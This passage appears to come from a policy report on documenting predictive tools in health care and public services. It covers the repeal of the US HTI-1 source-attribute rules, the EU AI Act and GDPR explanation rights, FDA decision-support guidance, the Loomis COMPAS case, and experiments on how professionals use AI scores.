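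| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

Developers could mark some of this information as unavailable, chiefly the items on outside tests, effects on patients and local results. A tool could therefore meet the requirement without anyone having tested it outside the developer's own data, but a hospital's purchasing committee would at least know this and could ask about it. When one of Epic's briefs did not mention an outside test, a customer could not tell whether Epic had run none or had run one and left it out.

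The rule required the software to let a limited set of identified users view the attributes in plain language and change or add to them. A hospital could use this to record its own test results or describe a model it had built. The rule did not require the attributes to appear beside each prediction, and a hospital could leave most of its nurses without access to them.

For a nurse responding to an alert, the list has some of the same gaps as the voluntary formats. It has no entry for the threshold or for when to stop using the tool. The regulation called for measures of validity without specifying which, so a developer could report an AUC and leave out the share of alerts that are right. The attributes were better suited to someone deciding whether to buy or switch on a tool.

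HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of each predictive tool they supplied. They had to analyse threats to its validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, take steps to reduce them, and set rules for how they acquired and used data. For example, a readmission model that counts only returns to the same hospital underestimates the risk for patients who go elsewhere. A developer that noticed this had to act on it as well as describe it. Developers also had to review their documents and practices every year.

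### From 34 removals to 14

ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed the repeal on 29 December 2025 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). The proposal covered much more than the source attributes. It would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one on decision support.

The HTI-5 proposed rule drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate criteria but asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion and the privacy and security criteria unchanged. Other hospital and clinician commenters objected that without standard disclosures, providers would have to do more of the AI vetting, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*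 (2026). Nonalgorithmic says that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal.

ONC does not decide rules by counting comments, and the commenters had their own interests. Hospitals received the information at no separate charge, while developers had to produce it. ONC did revise much of its proposal. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34 and keeps the privacy and security criteria. But it still drops the source attributes, along with the duty to manage risk and the yearly review.

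The final rule also drops the shorter list of attributes for simpler tools, such as reminders based on a clinical guideline. It still requires that users be able to give feedback on the advice from those tools.

ONC explains that removing a criterion doesn't oblige developers to remove the feature behind it. That is reassuring for features such as family health history, which the final rule also takes out of the programme, because doctors would notice if it disappeared from the record. It is less reassuring for documentation, because a developer could leave the page of attributes in place but stop updating it. Two versions later, the page would describe a model that the hospital no longer uses. An out-of-date page could be worse than none, since a reader has no particular reason to doubt it.

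### Did clinicians read the attributes?

According to National Law Review, ONC based its case for removal partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. These reports are very likely true, since lack of time came up in both the American and the Dutch interviews, and few doctors would stop while treating a patient to read about the demographics of an external test.

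The evidence has a weakness because it comes from the companies that had to pay for compliance. Those companies are also the most likely to know, since they run the software and can see what users open. But HTI-1 did not require them to count how often users opened each source attribute or to publish the counts by job. Without such counts, ONC could not tell whether nobody used a page or only a few important people did.

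A hypothetical hospital shows how large that difference can be. It has ten predictive tools, and each of the six members of its AI committee opens every tool's attributes twice a year, for a total of 120 openings. If the tools display 600,000 scores a year, that is one opening for every 5,000 scores, and a developer could truthfully report that hardly anyone looks. But suppose the committee learns from one of those pages that a tool's training data excluded children, and decides not to switch it on in the children's ward. Every child on the ward benefits from that decision, even though no nurse there has read the page.

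Poor design can also cause low use. Developers decided where to put the attributes and how to word them, within the limits of the rule. If doctors had to leave the patient's record and search through two menus, how often they opened the attributes depended on that effort as well as on the value of the information. ONC could have asked for a two-sentence summary beside the score. The clinicians in Mingels's study wanted something like that, and it would have addressed the complaint about time more directly than repeal does.

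### What less than a year could show

The proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The requirement had been in force for three days short of a year when ONC published the proposal, so the agency had even less experience to draw on while drafting it.

How much the lack of evidence should count depends on how likely evidence was to appear. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the attributes are useful and that they are not. She also thinks that if they were useful, there was a 10% chance that someone would have published good evidence of it in the first year. If they were useless, there would be none. The probability that they are useful, given that no evidence appeared, is then

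(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

She should hardly change her mind. If ONC had required hospitals and developers to measure the effects, the chance of finding evidence might have been 90%, and finding none would have lowered her estimate to about 9%. Nobody was required to measure them, so the first calculation is closer to what happened.

A good study would also have been difficult. The requirement took effect for all certified software at once, leaving no similar certified tools without attributes for comparison. Hospitals rarely buy predictive tools, and when a committee rejects a bad one, nobody can count the injuries this prevented. Researchers could have run a smaller experiment in which committees reviewed the same tools with and without the attributes. Some tools would have serious faults, such as predicting a proxy instead of the intended outcome or being trained on data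 from the wrong patients. The experiment would test whether the attributes helped committees find these faults without rejecting more of the good tools.

Supporters of the attributes also need this evidence, because a safety team may sincerely say that it reads them, but that doesn't show that its decisions improve. The experiments on explanations found that people can value information that does little for their judgement.

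HTI-5 removes one place where information about the use of decision support might have appeared. Developers will no longer submit plans for testing their certified products in real use, and they will report results only for the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

ONC based its decision on policy as well as evidence about readers. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says that it follows executive orders on deregulation and aims to reduce the burden on developers. A year without proof that a requirement is useful is a reason to remove it if requirements must be shown to be useful to be kept, but a very weak reason if the agency must first show that a safeguard has failed. Much of the disagreement is about which of these standards to apply, and more data on clinicians' reading habits would not settle it.

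### Costs and competitors

HHS expects HTI-5 to save more than $1.5 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, including the 14 criteria it removes, so it is not an estimate of what source attributes cost. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued that the burden of compliance discouraged investment.

Commenters replied that the work would move to hospitals. Whether that increases the total work depends on how many hospitals want the information. Suppose a developer spends 300 hours a year documenting a tool that 500 hospitals use. Without a standard document, each hospital that wants the same facts might need ten hours to request, chase and check them. That adds up to 5,000 hours if all 500 hospitals do so, but only 200 if 20 do. The totals are equal at 30 hospitals, before counting the time the developer spends answering each of them.

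The argument about cost therefore depends on how many hospitals used the attributes. ONC is right that developers were wasting their time if almost no hospital did, but if even a modest share did, it takes less time for one developer to write the facts down once than for each of those hospitals to find them. Even the comparison at 20 hospitals is incomplete, because the other 480 save time only by going without the information.

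In response to the general complaint about moving costs to customers, ONC wrote in the final rule, as quoted by Legal 500, that the prices customers pay probably already include the costs of the removed features, and that separate charges could make those costs easier to see. But ONC assumes in its own analysis that developers will put their savings into innovation instead of lowering prices directly. A hospital could therefore pay the same for its record system and also pay someone to find the information that the source attributes used to provide.

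Developers had a stronger complaint about how the rule treated competitors. The company that built the hospital's record system had to document its readmission score, while a start-up selling a similar score did not, even though the risk to patients doesn't depend on which company sold the score. A regulator could treat them equally by extending the duty to everyone, but ONC's rule worked through the certification of record software and could not easily reach companies outside that programme. Repeal also treats the two companies equally, but it leaves the hospital with no right under this rule to documentation from either.

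### The readers outside the ward

Some commenters expected the source attributes to be read by the hospital teams responsible for AI governance, purchasing and safety. These people work for the deploying organisation and may never see a patient. A committee could ask for the attributes before a tool went live and later compare the developer's promises with the results.

The attributes were most valuable when they provided information that a hospital's team couldn't find itself. A hospital can run a silent test to measure how many alerts are right, but the scores won't show which patients the developer excluded from the training data, who paid for the work, or whether anyone has tested the tool elsewhere.

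The target is another example. A hospital that buys a score trained to predict costs might find that patients with high scores are readmitted more often and conclude that the tool works. It would be much more likely to look for a problem if the developer had described the score as "predicted health-care cost". HTI-1 called for developers to describe the value that a tool produces, but the hospital would have learned very little from a vague entry such as "risk score from 0 to 100".

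Professionals depend on these teams for what they know about a tool. For example, someone reads in the documentation that a sepsis model was never tested in intensive care and puts a warning on a nurse's screen. The documentation can be useful to the nurse even if she never opens it, so ONC's observation about clinicians and the hospitals' reply can both be right.

The reply is weaker for hospitals that have no such team. A hospital without the staff to test a model may also have nobody to read 31 entries about it, so ONC could say that the attributes had no readers there. Such a hospital might have benefited indirectly if larger hospitals found a fault and made the developer fix it, but nobody has measured how often that happened.

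### What still applies after 28 December

Hospitals can ask for the same information in their contracts. Existing contracts may already require developers to provide some of it, and National Law Review advises developers to check their remaining obligations to customers. In new contracts, a large hospital group can insist on the full list and on notice of every change to the model. A rural hospital with one supplier has less bargaining power and may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Hospitals could reduce this gap in bargaining power by agreeing on a common list of questions and refusing to buy without answers. The 31 attributes, plus the threshold, the positive predictive value and a rule for stopping, would be a reasonable first draft of that list.

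The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence for predictive software that counts as a medical device, but many of the decision-support tools in record systems fall outside its review. Developers can also keep filling in voluntary documents, such as the Coalition for Health AI's card or the Duke label, and those with good results have good reason to. But a company whose tool did badly in an outside test has good reason not to, and when a document is missing, the hospital may be unable to tell whether the company is withholding a bad result or just avoiding the paperwork.

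Federal nondiscrimination law still applies, and ONC cited it, along with the FDA's authority, as a reason its own requirement was unnecessary. The health-care rule under that law requires hospitals and other covered providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. But the developer has the list of inputs. Under HTI-1, a hospital could look up several of those inputs for any tool that came with its certified software. Now it has to ask, and a developer that regards its inputs as a trade secret may refuse. The nondiscrimination rule is therefore likely to work less well without the HTI-1 requirement.

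Developers also have no federal obligation now to keep checking a predictive tool once a hospital is using it, according to Nonalgorithmic. That may not be true of tools that count as medical devices. For other tools, a hospital that wants to know whether last year's figures still hold will have to measure them itself or pay someone to do it.

According to Legal 500's article on information blocking, ONC could revisit parts of AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which HHS could propose before the end of 2026. If ONC brings back any disclosure requirement, it could ask developers to count how many people in each job open the information and to publish the totals. It could also ask a sample of hospitals whether they had rejected, restricted or switched off a tool because of what they read.

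## What professionals, regulators and affected people each need

The argument over source attributes was partly about who would read them, and a page written for every reader can easily fail to meet any reader's needs. A professional has to decide a case, often within minutes. A regulator has to decide whether a company may sell a system or an organisation may use it, and can take months. The affected person usually hears about the prediction afterwards, if at all, and wants to understand the result and perhaps contest it.

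### Three readers of one score

Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever. A sepsis model estimates his risk at 9%, below the 15% that triggers an alert, and the doctor sends him home. The next night he comes back with septic shock (a dangerous fall in blood pressure) and spends two weeks in intensive care.

| Reader | Question | Document that should answer it |
|---|---|---|
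| Doctor | Which of his results did the model have, and how old were they? | The screen beside the score |
| Doctor | How many patients with sepsis score below 15%? | A fact label with the hospital's own figures |
| Regulator | Does the evidence cover emergency patients, or only people already in hospital? | The company's technical file |
| Regulator | Did the company test the model on patients it had not trained on, and how did results vary by age? | The test report in that file |
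| Regulator | What will the company do if the model gets worse? | The monitoring plan |
| Patient | Did the hospital use a predictive system on me? | A notice, or his medical record |
| Patient | Did the score affect the decision to send me home? | The doctor's note from that evening |
| Patient | Which facts about me did the software use, and were they right? | A list of his own input values |
| Patient | Who can look at this again? | The hospital's written explanation |

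All three readers care about inputs, but for different reasons. The doctor needs to know which of this patient's inputs are missing or out of date. The regulator wants to know whether the company chose sensible inputs and tested what happens when one fails. The patient wants to see the values because he may be the only person who can spot a wrong one. In this case, the ambulance crew had measured a low blood pressure at his home, but their reading never reached the hospital's records. A nurse measured it after he had received fluids, and by then it was normal.

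A patient can't learn from a model card or fact label whether the score influenced his doctor, because these describe the model rather than the decision. The doctor has to answer that, and her answer is more convincing if she wrote it down before she knew the outcome. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that a reader who has only the record of any decision and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it can be relied on for, work through it again and challenge it. The record must also be true, and if someone wrote it afterwards, a reader can't tell an accurate account from an excuse.

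### How the EU AI Act divides the information

The European Union's AI Act gives each reader something different when a system counts as high-risk.

| Reader | Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation and its professionals | Article 13 | Instructions for use, including the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to interpret its output |
| | Article 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system |
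| | Article 26 | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and notice to people affected by certain systems |
| Authorities | Article 11 and Annex IV | A technical file on the design, training data, tests, risks and monitoring |
| Affected person | Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

The instructions go to the organisation, which has to decide what to pass on to a nurse or caseworker. They have no specific entry for what the developers designed the system to optimise. The nurse or caseworker may need this information because it could reveal a poor proxy, such as cost. The technical file has to include it, but only authorities can demand that file. A supplier could therefore describe the purpose in the instructions as "finding patients who need extra help" and state the target only in the technical file.

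Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including many medical devices.

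Some organisations will have even longer. If a system is already on the market by the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A welfare office that starts using a benefits score in early 2027 could therefore have more than three years to comply.

The amendment left Article 86's start date at 2 August 2026, so a person can now ask for an explanation. Until December 2027, however, Article 26 does not require the organisation to tell her that it used a predictive system, and its supplier doesn't have to provide the instructions. The amendment also postponed the rules for classifying systems, so the organisation might argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, and a court may have to decide whether that is right.

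The man with sepsis might not have this right even in 2028. Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III, and a medical device doesn't qualify just because Annex I makes it high-risk. Annex III does include systems for emergency patient triage, so his right could depend on whether the hospital used the sepsis score for triage.

The Act's general duty on staff training has applied since February 2025, but the 2026 amendment weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were AI literate, and now they only have to take measures to support AI literacy. A hospital could probably meet that duty with a general course that doesn't cover its sepsis model.

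### When a doctor's review replaces a regulator's

In the United States, the information a professional receives can help determine whether the regulator examines the software at all. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exclusion:

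- The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a single laboratory result.
- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without directing it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, the agency recommends that developers state the software's purpose, users, patients and inputs. They should explain in plain language how they developed and tested it, with enough detail for a doctor to judge whether the data represent her own patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for the patient she is treating. This is close to what clinicians asked for in interviews, but the list omits the threshold and the share of alerts that are right.

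One of the agency's examples is a program that reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA still considers it a device because the doctor can't see which information the program used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. If the developers supplied these facts, the program might not be regulated as a device.

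Information isn't enough when a decision is urgent, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review it. Software that detects sepsis and alerts staff is therefore a device, however good its label is. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the same tool predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

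Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. The agency kept its overall approach and still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

Replacing the regulator's review with a doctor's makes good sense for software that applies a published guideline, because a kidney specialist can check whether her patient meets the guideline's criteria. Relying on her review makes less sense for a model with hundreds of fitted weights. She can read that the developers tested the model on 20,000 patients and judge whether those patients resemble hers. But she can't repeat the test or find out whether the company left out a bad result, while a regulator can ask for the data.

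The condition also concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, which she may not actually do. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its most obvious error. The agency says some developers may need to test whether their information is usable. These tests should include wrong recommendations, because a doctor who says she understands a model may still follow its mistakes.

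### What patients want on a label

The exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers, so a patient's own review can't replace the regulator's. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) tested what patients want to know. In the study, 340 American adults compared 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. For each pair, they said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

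The table shows how much each change to a label raised the probability that people would choose the device, in percentage points.

| Change to the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Reports high accuracy instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Mentions oversight by the patient's own clinician | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Describes the benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
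| Lets patients opt in to data sharing instead of opting out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Mentions endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Reports a test on outside data instead of the developer's own | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Promises to look for faults in advance instead of reacting to them | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The result in the last row could easily be due to chance. The accuracy row compares good results with bad ones, so it doesn't show how much patients value having an accuracy figure at all.

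Two of the most influential items on the label are statements that somebody else has checked the device. Mentioning an outside test, which a regulator or hospital committee would look for early on, made little difference. Patients can't easily judge a test, so it is reasonable for them to ask whether someone qualified has done so. But their trust is justified only if that person does the job well, and a label that mentions oversight by a clinician is just as reassuring when the clinician barely looks at the results.

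Patients also differed in what made them more willing to use the device. Clinician oversight raised willingness by 30 points among people aged 55 or over, compared with 13 or 14 in the younger groups. High accuracy raised it by 21 points among people who were good at reading health information and by 8 among those who were less good at it.

Most patients would probably find the labels harder than these participants did, because the participants came from a registry of research volunteers and about 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. Even so, they agreed in 27% of ratings that a label was too mentally demanding. Zhu measured trust and willingness to use the device, so we can't tell from the study which label would help someone notice or challenge a wrong result. Being able to do that matters more to people who can't refuse the system.

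### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS scores

Eric Loomis had no such choice. In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

Before Loomis was sentenced, the corrections department gave the judge a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. His scores were high on all three risk scales: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge mentioned the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

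Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company treated its method as a trade secret. He also argued that using scores based on group data violated his right to an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly used his sex as a factor.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check his answers and criminal history in the COMPAS report, even though he couldn't see how the company weighed them. It accepted the use of sex as a factor to make the scores more accurate. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

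The Wisconsin court did limit how judges could use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must also include written cautions:

- The company has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
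- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- The developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge can do little with most of these cautions. She can't tell from the lack of a Wisconsin study whether this defendant's score is too high or too low. The caution about groups applies to any prediction based on past cases, including her own. She may either ignore the cautions or discount every score by a guessed amount.

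The cautions about local testing and intended use would have been more useful to a regulator, which could have kept COMPAS out of sentencing until someone had tested it in Wisconsin. The court instead left every judge to deal with the same unresolved doubts during a case.

Letting Loomis check his answers was somewhat useful because a wrong conviction date could have raised his score. But without the weights, his lawyer couldn't show how much an error mattered, and the judge couldn't tell whether using the score meant counting part of his record twice. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers.

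### A phone contract in Vienna

The EU's highest court took a different approach to secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce this decision, asked what the company must do in practice.

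The EU court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the affected person is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the company actually used her data to reach the result, according to a passage quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

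The man with sepsis could use an explanation like that. Suppose the ambulance's blood pressure reading would have doubled the model's estimate of his odds. His estimated risk would have risen from 9% to about 17%, and the software would have raised an alert. The hospital can tell him this in two sentences without revealing the model's other weights.

If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). This improves on what happened to Loomis because someone outside the company can examine the claim of secrecy, but it only helps if the authority or court has people who understand the model. FDA expects developers seeking its exemption to provide an adequate plain-language description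 of their software, even if the software is proprietary.

The GDPR right in CK's case applies to automated decisions, so an organisation may avoid it by having a professional make the final decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions with a human in the loop. Even under the GDPR, a purely formal review isn't enough to avoid the right. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU court treated the score itself as an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. An agency whose caseworkers approve almost every recommendation might face the same argument.

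A right to an explanation doesn't guarantee a useful one. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under another EU law to explain why they had restricted content or accounts. Eighteen included no free-text explanation of why the material broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the results. Still, a hospital could similarly write "software supported the decision, and a doctor made it" without giving the patient any real idea of the reasons for the decision.

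### Gaming, privacy and length

Allegheny County worried about call screeners gaming its tool, but parents could change their behaviour too. A mother who knows that the inputs include behavioural health records might avoid treatment for depression in case it raises her score. That would be bad for her and her children. But keeping the inputs secret would stop her from correcting a false record, and she might hear rumours about them anyway. If an input discourages people from getting help, the county should consider dropping it.

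Explaining a past score carries less risk of gaming than publishing the full formula in advance. The mother can't change last month's records, though she may learn something about how the next score will be calculated. A regulator has no case to decide, so it can safely see the whole formula.

Privacy is a harder problem in child welfare because a family's score can depend on several people's records. Suppose an uncle's criminal record raised the score. A call screener may need to know this, but the uncle may not want his sister to find out. Telling her that "another adult's record" raised the score won't protect him if he is the only other adult in the home. The county could let an independent reviewer check his record and tell her whether it was accurate, without revealing its contents. She would have to trust the reviewer, but she wouldn't have to rely on the county's word alone.

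Under the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can sometimes examine a system's documentation on behalf of the people it affects. The 2026 amendment allows them to request it through the market surveillance authority. For example, an equality body investigating complaints from disabled parents could ask for test results that no single parent could obtain, then tell the parents whether the system performed worse for families like theirs.

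These readers also need documents of very different lengths. The FDA advises developers to put the most relevant information first and make further detail available. But a summary can hide a problem that is obvious in the full file. "Tested on adults of all ages" might be true of a study with only 12 patients over 85. The organisation should have someone compare the summary with the full file, and do it again whenever the model changes.

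### When a patient asks the doctor

The patient with sepsis will probably put his questions to the doctor who sent him home, and the doctor depends on both the deploying organisation and the supplier for the answers. Article 86 makes the deploying organisation responsible for explaining, and Agent Liability EU notes that the supplier's job is to give that organisation the information it needs.

She might tell him, "The software estimated a 9% risk of sepsis, and it alerts us at 15%. It didn't have the ambulance's blood pressure reading. I sent you home because you were alert and your blood pressure was normal when we checked it." To say this, she needs the target, the threshold, the input values and her own note from that evening. If the hospital showed her only a green light, she can't tell him much more than that.

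She also needs to know whether the 9% is a real probability, because some sepsis scores, including those from Epic's revised model, are not real probabilities. The hospital could use its own records to give her a sentence for patients, such as "About two in 100 patients with a score like yours turned out to have sepsis."

A duty to explain may change what professionals write. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about keeping records for accountability. Most who noticed a change thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. A doctor who expects a complaint might write "considered AI score" every time, whether or not she looked at it. The hospital could check her notes against the software's log of which scores she opened.

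Professionals and regulators also need information from affected people. The doctor didn't know the ambulance's reading was missing, and the regulator couldn't have found that fault in the company's file, because it arose from how this hospital connected its systems. The patient's wife might remember the paramedics saying his blood pressure was low. If she asks about it and the hospital investigates, it may find that no ambulance readings have reached the model for months.

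## Interfaces that draw out expert knowledge

Suppose the emergency doctor had asked the paramedics about the man's blood pressure before she sent him home. She would have had information the model didn't have, and she could have set aside its 9% estimate. But unless she recorded the problem, the next doctor would have had to discover it again the following night.

An interface can help a professional decide a case by showing her where the model lacks something she knows. It can also record what she knows so that colleagues and developers can use it. Many designs do only one of these. A reminder that the score might leave out ambulance readings would have helped the doctor with her patient, but the hospital would have learned nothing from it. A form that she filled in after the man had gone home would have informed the hospital, but too late to help her treat him.

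### Judging before the score appears

In the simplest design, the professional commits to a judgement before she sees the prediction, so that she starts from her own knowledge of the case. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet health-care company. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw an AI's estimates together with the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the estimates and could revise their answers.

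| Measure | Estimates shown at once | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, on less disputed findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, on less disputed findings | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |
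| Agreement that the AI made them faster, out of 7 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

The radiologists who judged first followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Let *a* be the share of findings on which the AI is right. On the less disputed findings, the two groups would be equally accurate when

0.96*a* + 0.62(1 − *a*) = 0.94*a* + 0.66(1 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 2/3. Judging first would therefore raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so the design had little chance to help. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the calculation treats a missed finding and a false one as equally bad. Still, an organisation with a very accurate system shouldn't expect much extra accuracy from this design.

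The AI influenced radiologists most on minor findings. When it flagged something that wasn't urgent, 76% of answers agreed with it in the group that saw its estimates at once, compared with 65% in the group that judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The flag itself also seemed to influence answers. It appeared when the estimate reached 60%, and radiologists who saw it at once reported 48% of findings just above that threshold but only 20% of those just below it. Among those who judged first, the figures were 40% and 25%.

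Radiologists who judged each image before seeing the AI's estimates took no longer, which surprised the researchers, but they rated the AI much lower for speed. They had finished with each image by the time the estimates appeared, and they rarely reopened it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Recording an answer first can protect a professional from the system's mistakes, but it can also make her less willing to correct her own.

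Radiologists who saw the estimates immediately seem to have taken disagreement more seriously. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the other group. All of them knew their answers would not affect any dog's treatment. They also had no clinical history, which is information a radiologist might have and an image model would lack.

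In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three designs meant to make people think harder. They asked 199 people recruited online to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. The three designs made people answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion, which the ordinary designs showed immediately.

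When the AI was wrong, people using the more demanding designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs undid a little under half of the harm from bad suggestions. Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient about as often with the demanding designs (57%) as with the ordinary ones (56%).

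People rated the demanding designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Professionals might object more strongly to the delay. A radiologist who reads 100 images a day would spend 50 minutes waiting.

Recording a judgement first can also help show how a score influences decisions, even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a call screener writes "close" before she sees a score of 19 and "investigate" afterwards. The county then knows that the score probably changed her mind. If it has only her final decision, it can't tell whether she agreed with the score or deferred to it. The county could learn this by asking for a first judgement on a random one in 20 calls.

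### Prompts for what the model lacks

After showing the score, the screen can list facts that the model lacks and prompt the professional to consider them. Holstein and colleagues tested such prompts with 664 Americans who estimated the prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a price from a model that had only five of them. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the quality of the materials and finish, and the type of heating.

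One group got no prompt. A second got a message at the start that listed the three facts the model lacked. A third got the same message and also saw those facts highlighted for every house. Everyone learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses but not after the last 12. The main results come from the last 12.

The highlighting changed how people used the model. Participants who had browsed many homes tended to rely on their own reading of the facts, and some ignored the model entirely. With constant reminders, they were more likely to combine the model's price estimate with the facts it lacked. One participant described starting from the estimate, then adjusting it for the bathrooms and materials.

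Designers would want that effect, but the estimates did not become reliably more accurate. On average, people without prompts came about $17,500 closer to the true price than the model did, and people with constant reminders came about $20,200 closer, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Less experienced participants who got only the opening message did worse than similar participants who got no prompt. They may have remembered that the model lacked something but forgotten what.

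Eight facts are easy to read, and about 80% of all participants mentioned using at least one of the facts that the model lacked. A prompt might help more with a tool like Allegheny's, because a worker can't tell what is missing by glancing through several hundred inputs.

The heating example shows a more serious problem with this kind of prompt. The model had no data on heating, but adding it would have improved the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, because other facts already carried much of the same information. When the prompts pointed out the heating, less experienced participants gave it weight at first, but stopped once they had seen some true prices. A call screener often never learns what happened to a family, so she might keep adjusting for a useless fact for years.

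An agency should prompt staff only for facts that it has reason to think affect the outcome and that the model's inputs don't already cover. At a child-welfare hotline, the prompt could be "This score does not include today's call. Did the caller describe an injury or a danger tonight?" That would be more useful than listing everything the model lacks.

### Steering a search for similar patients

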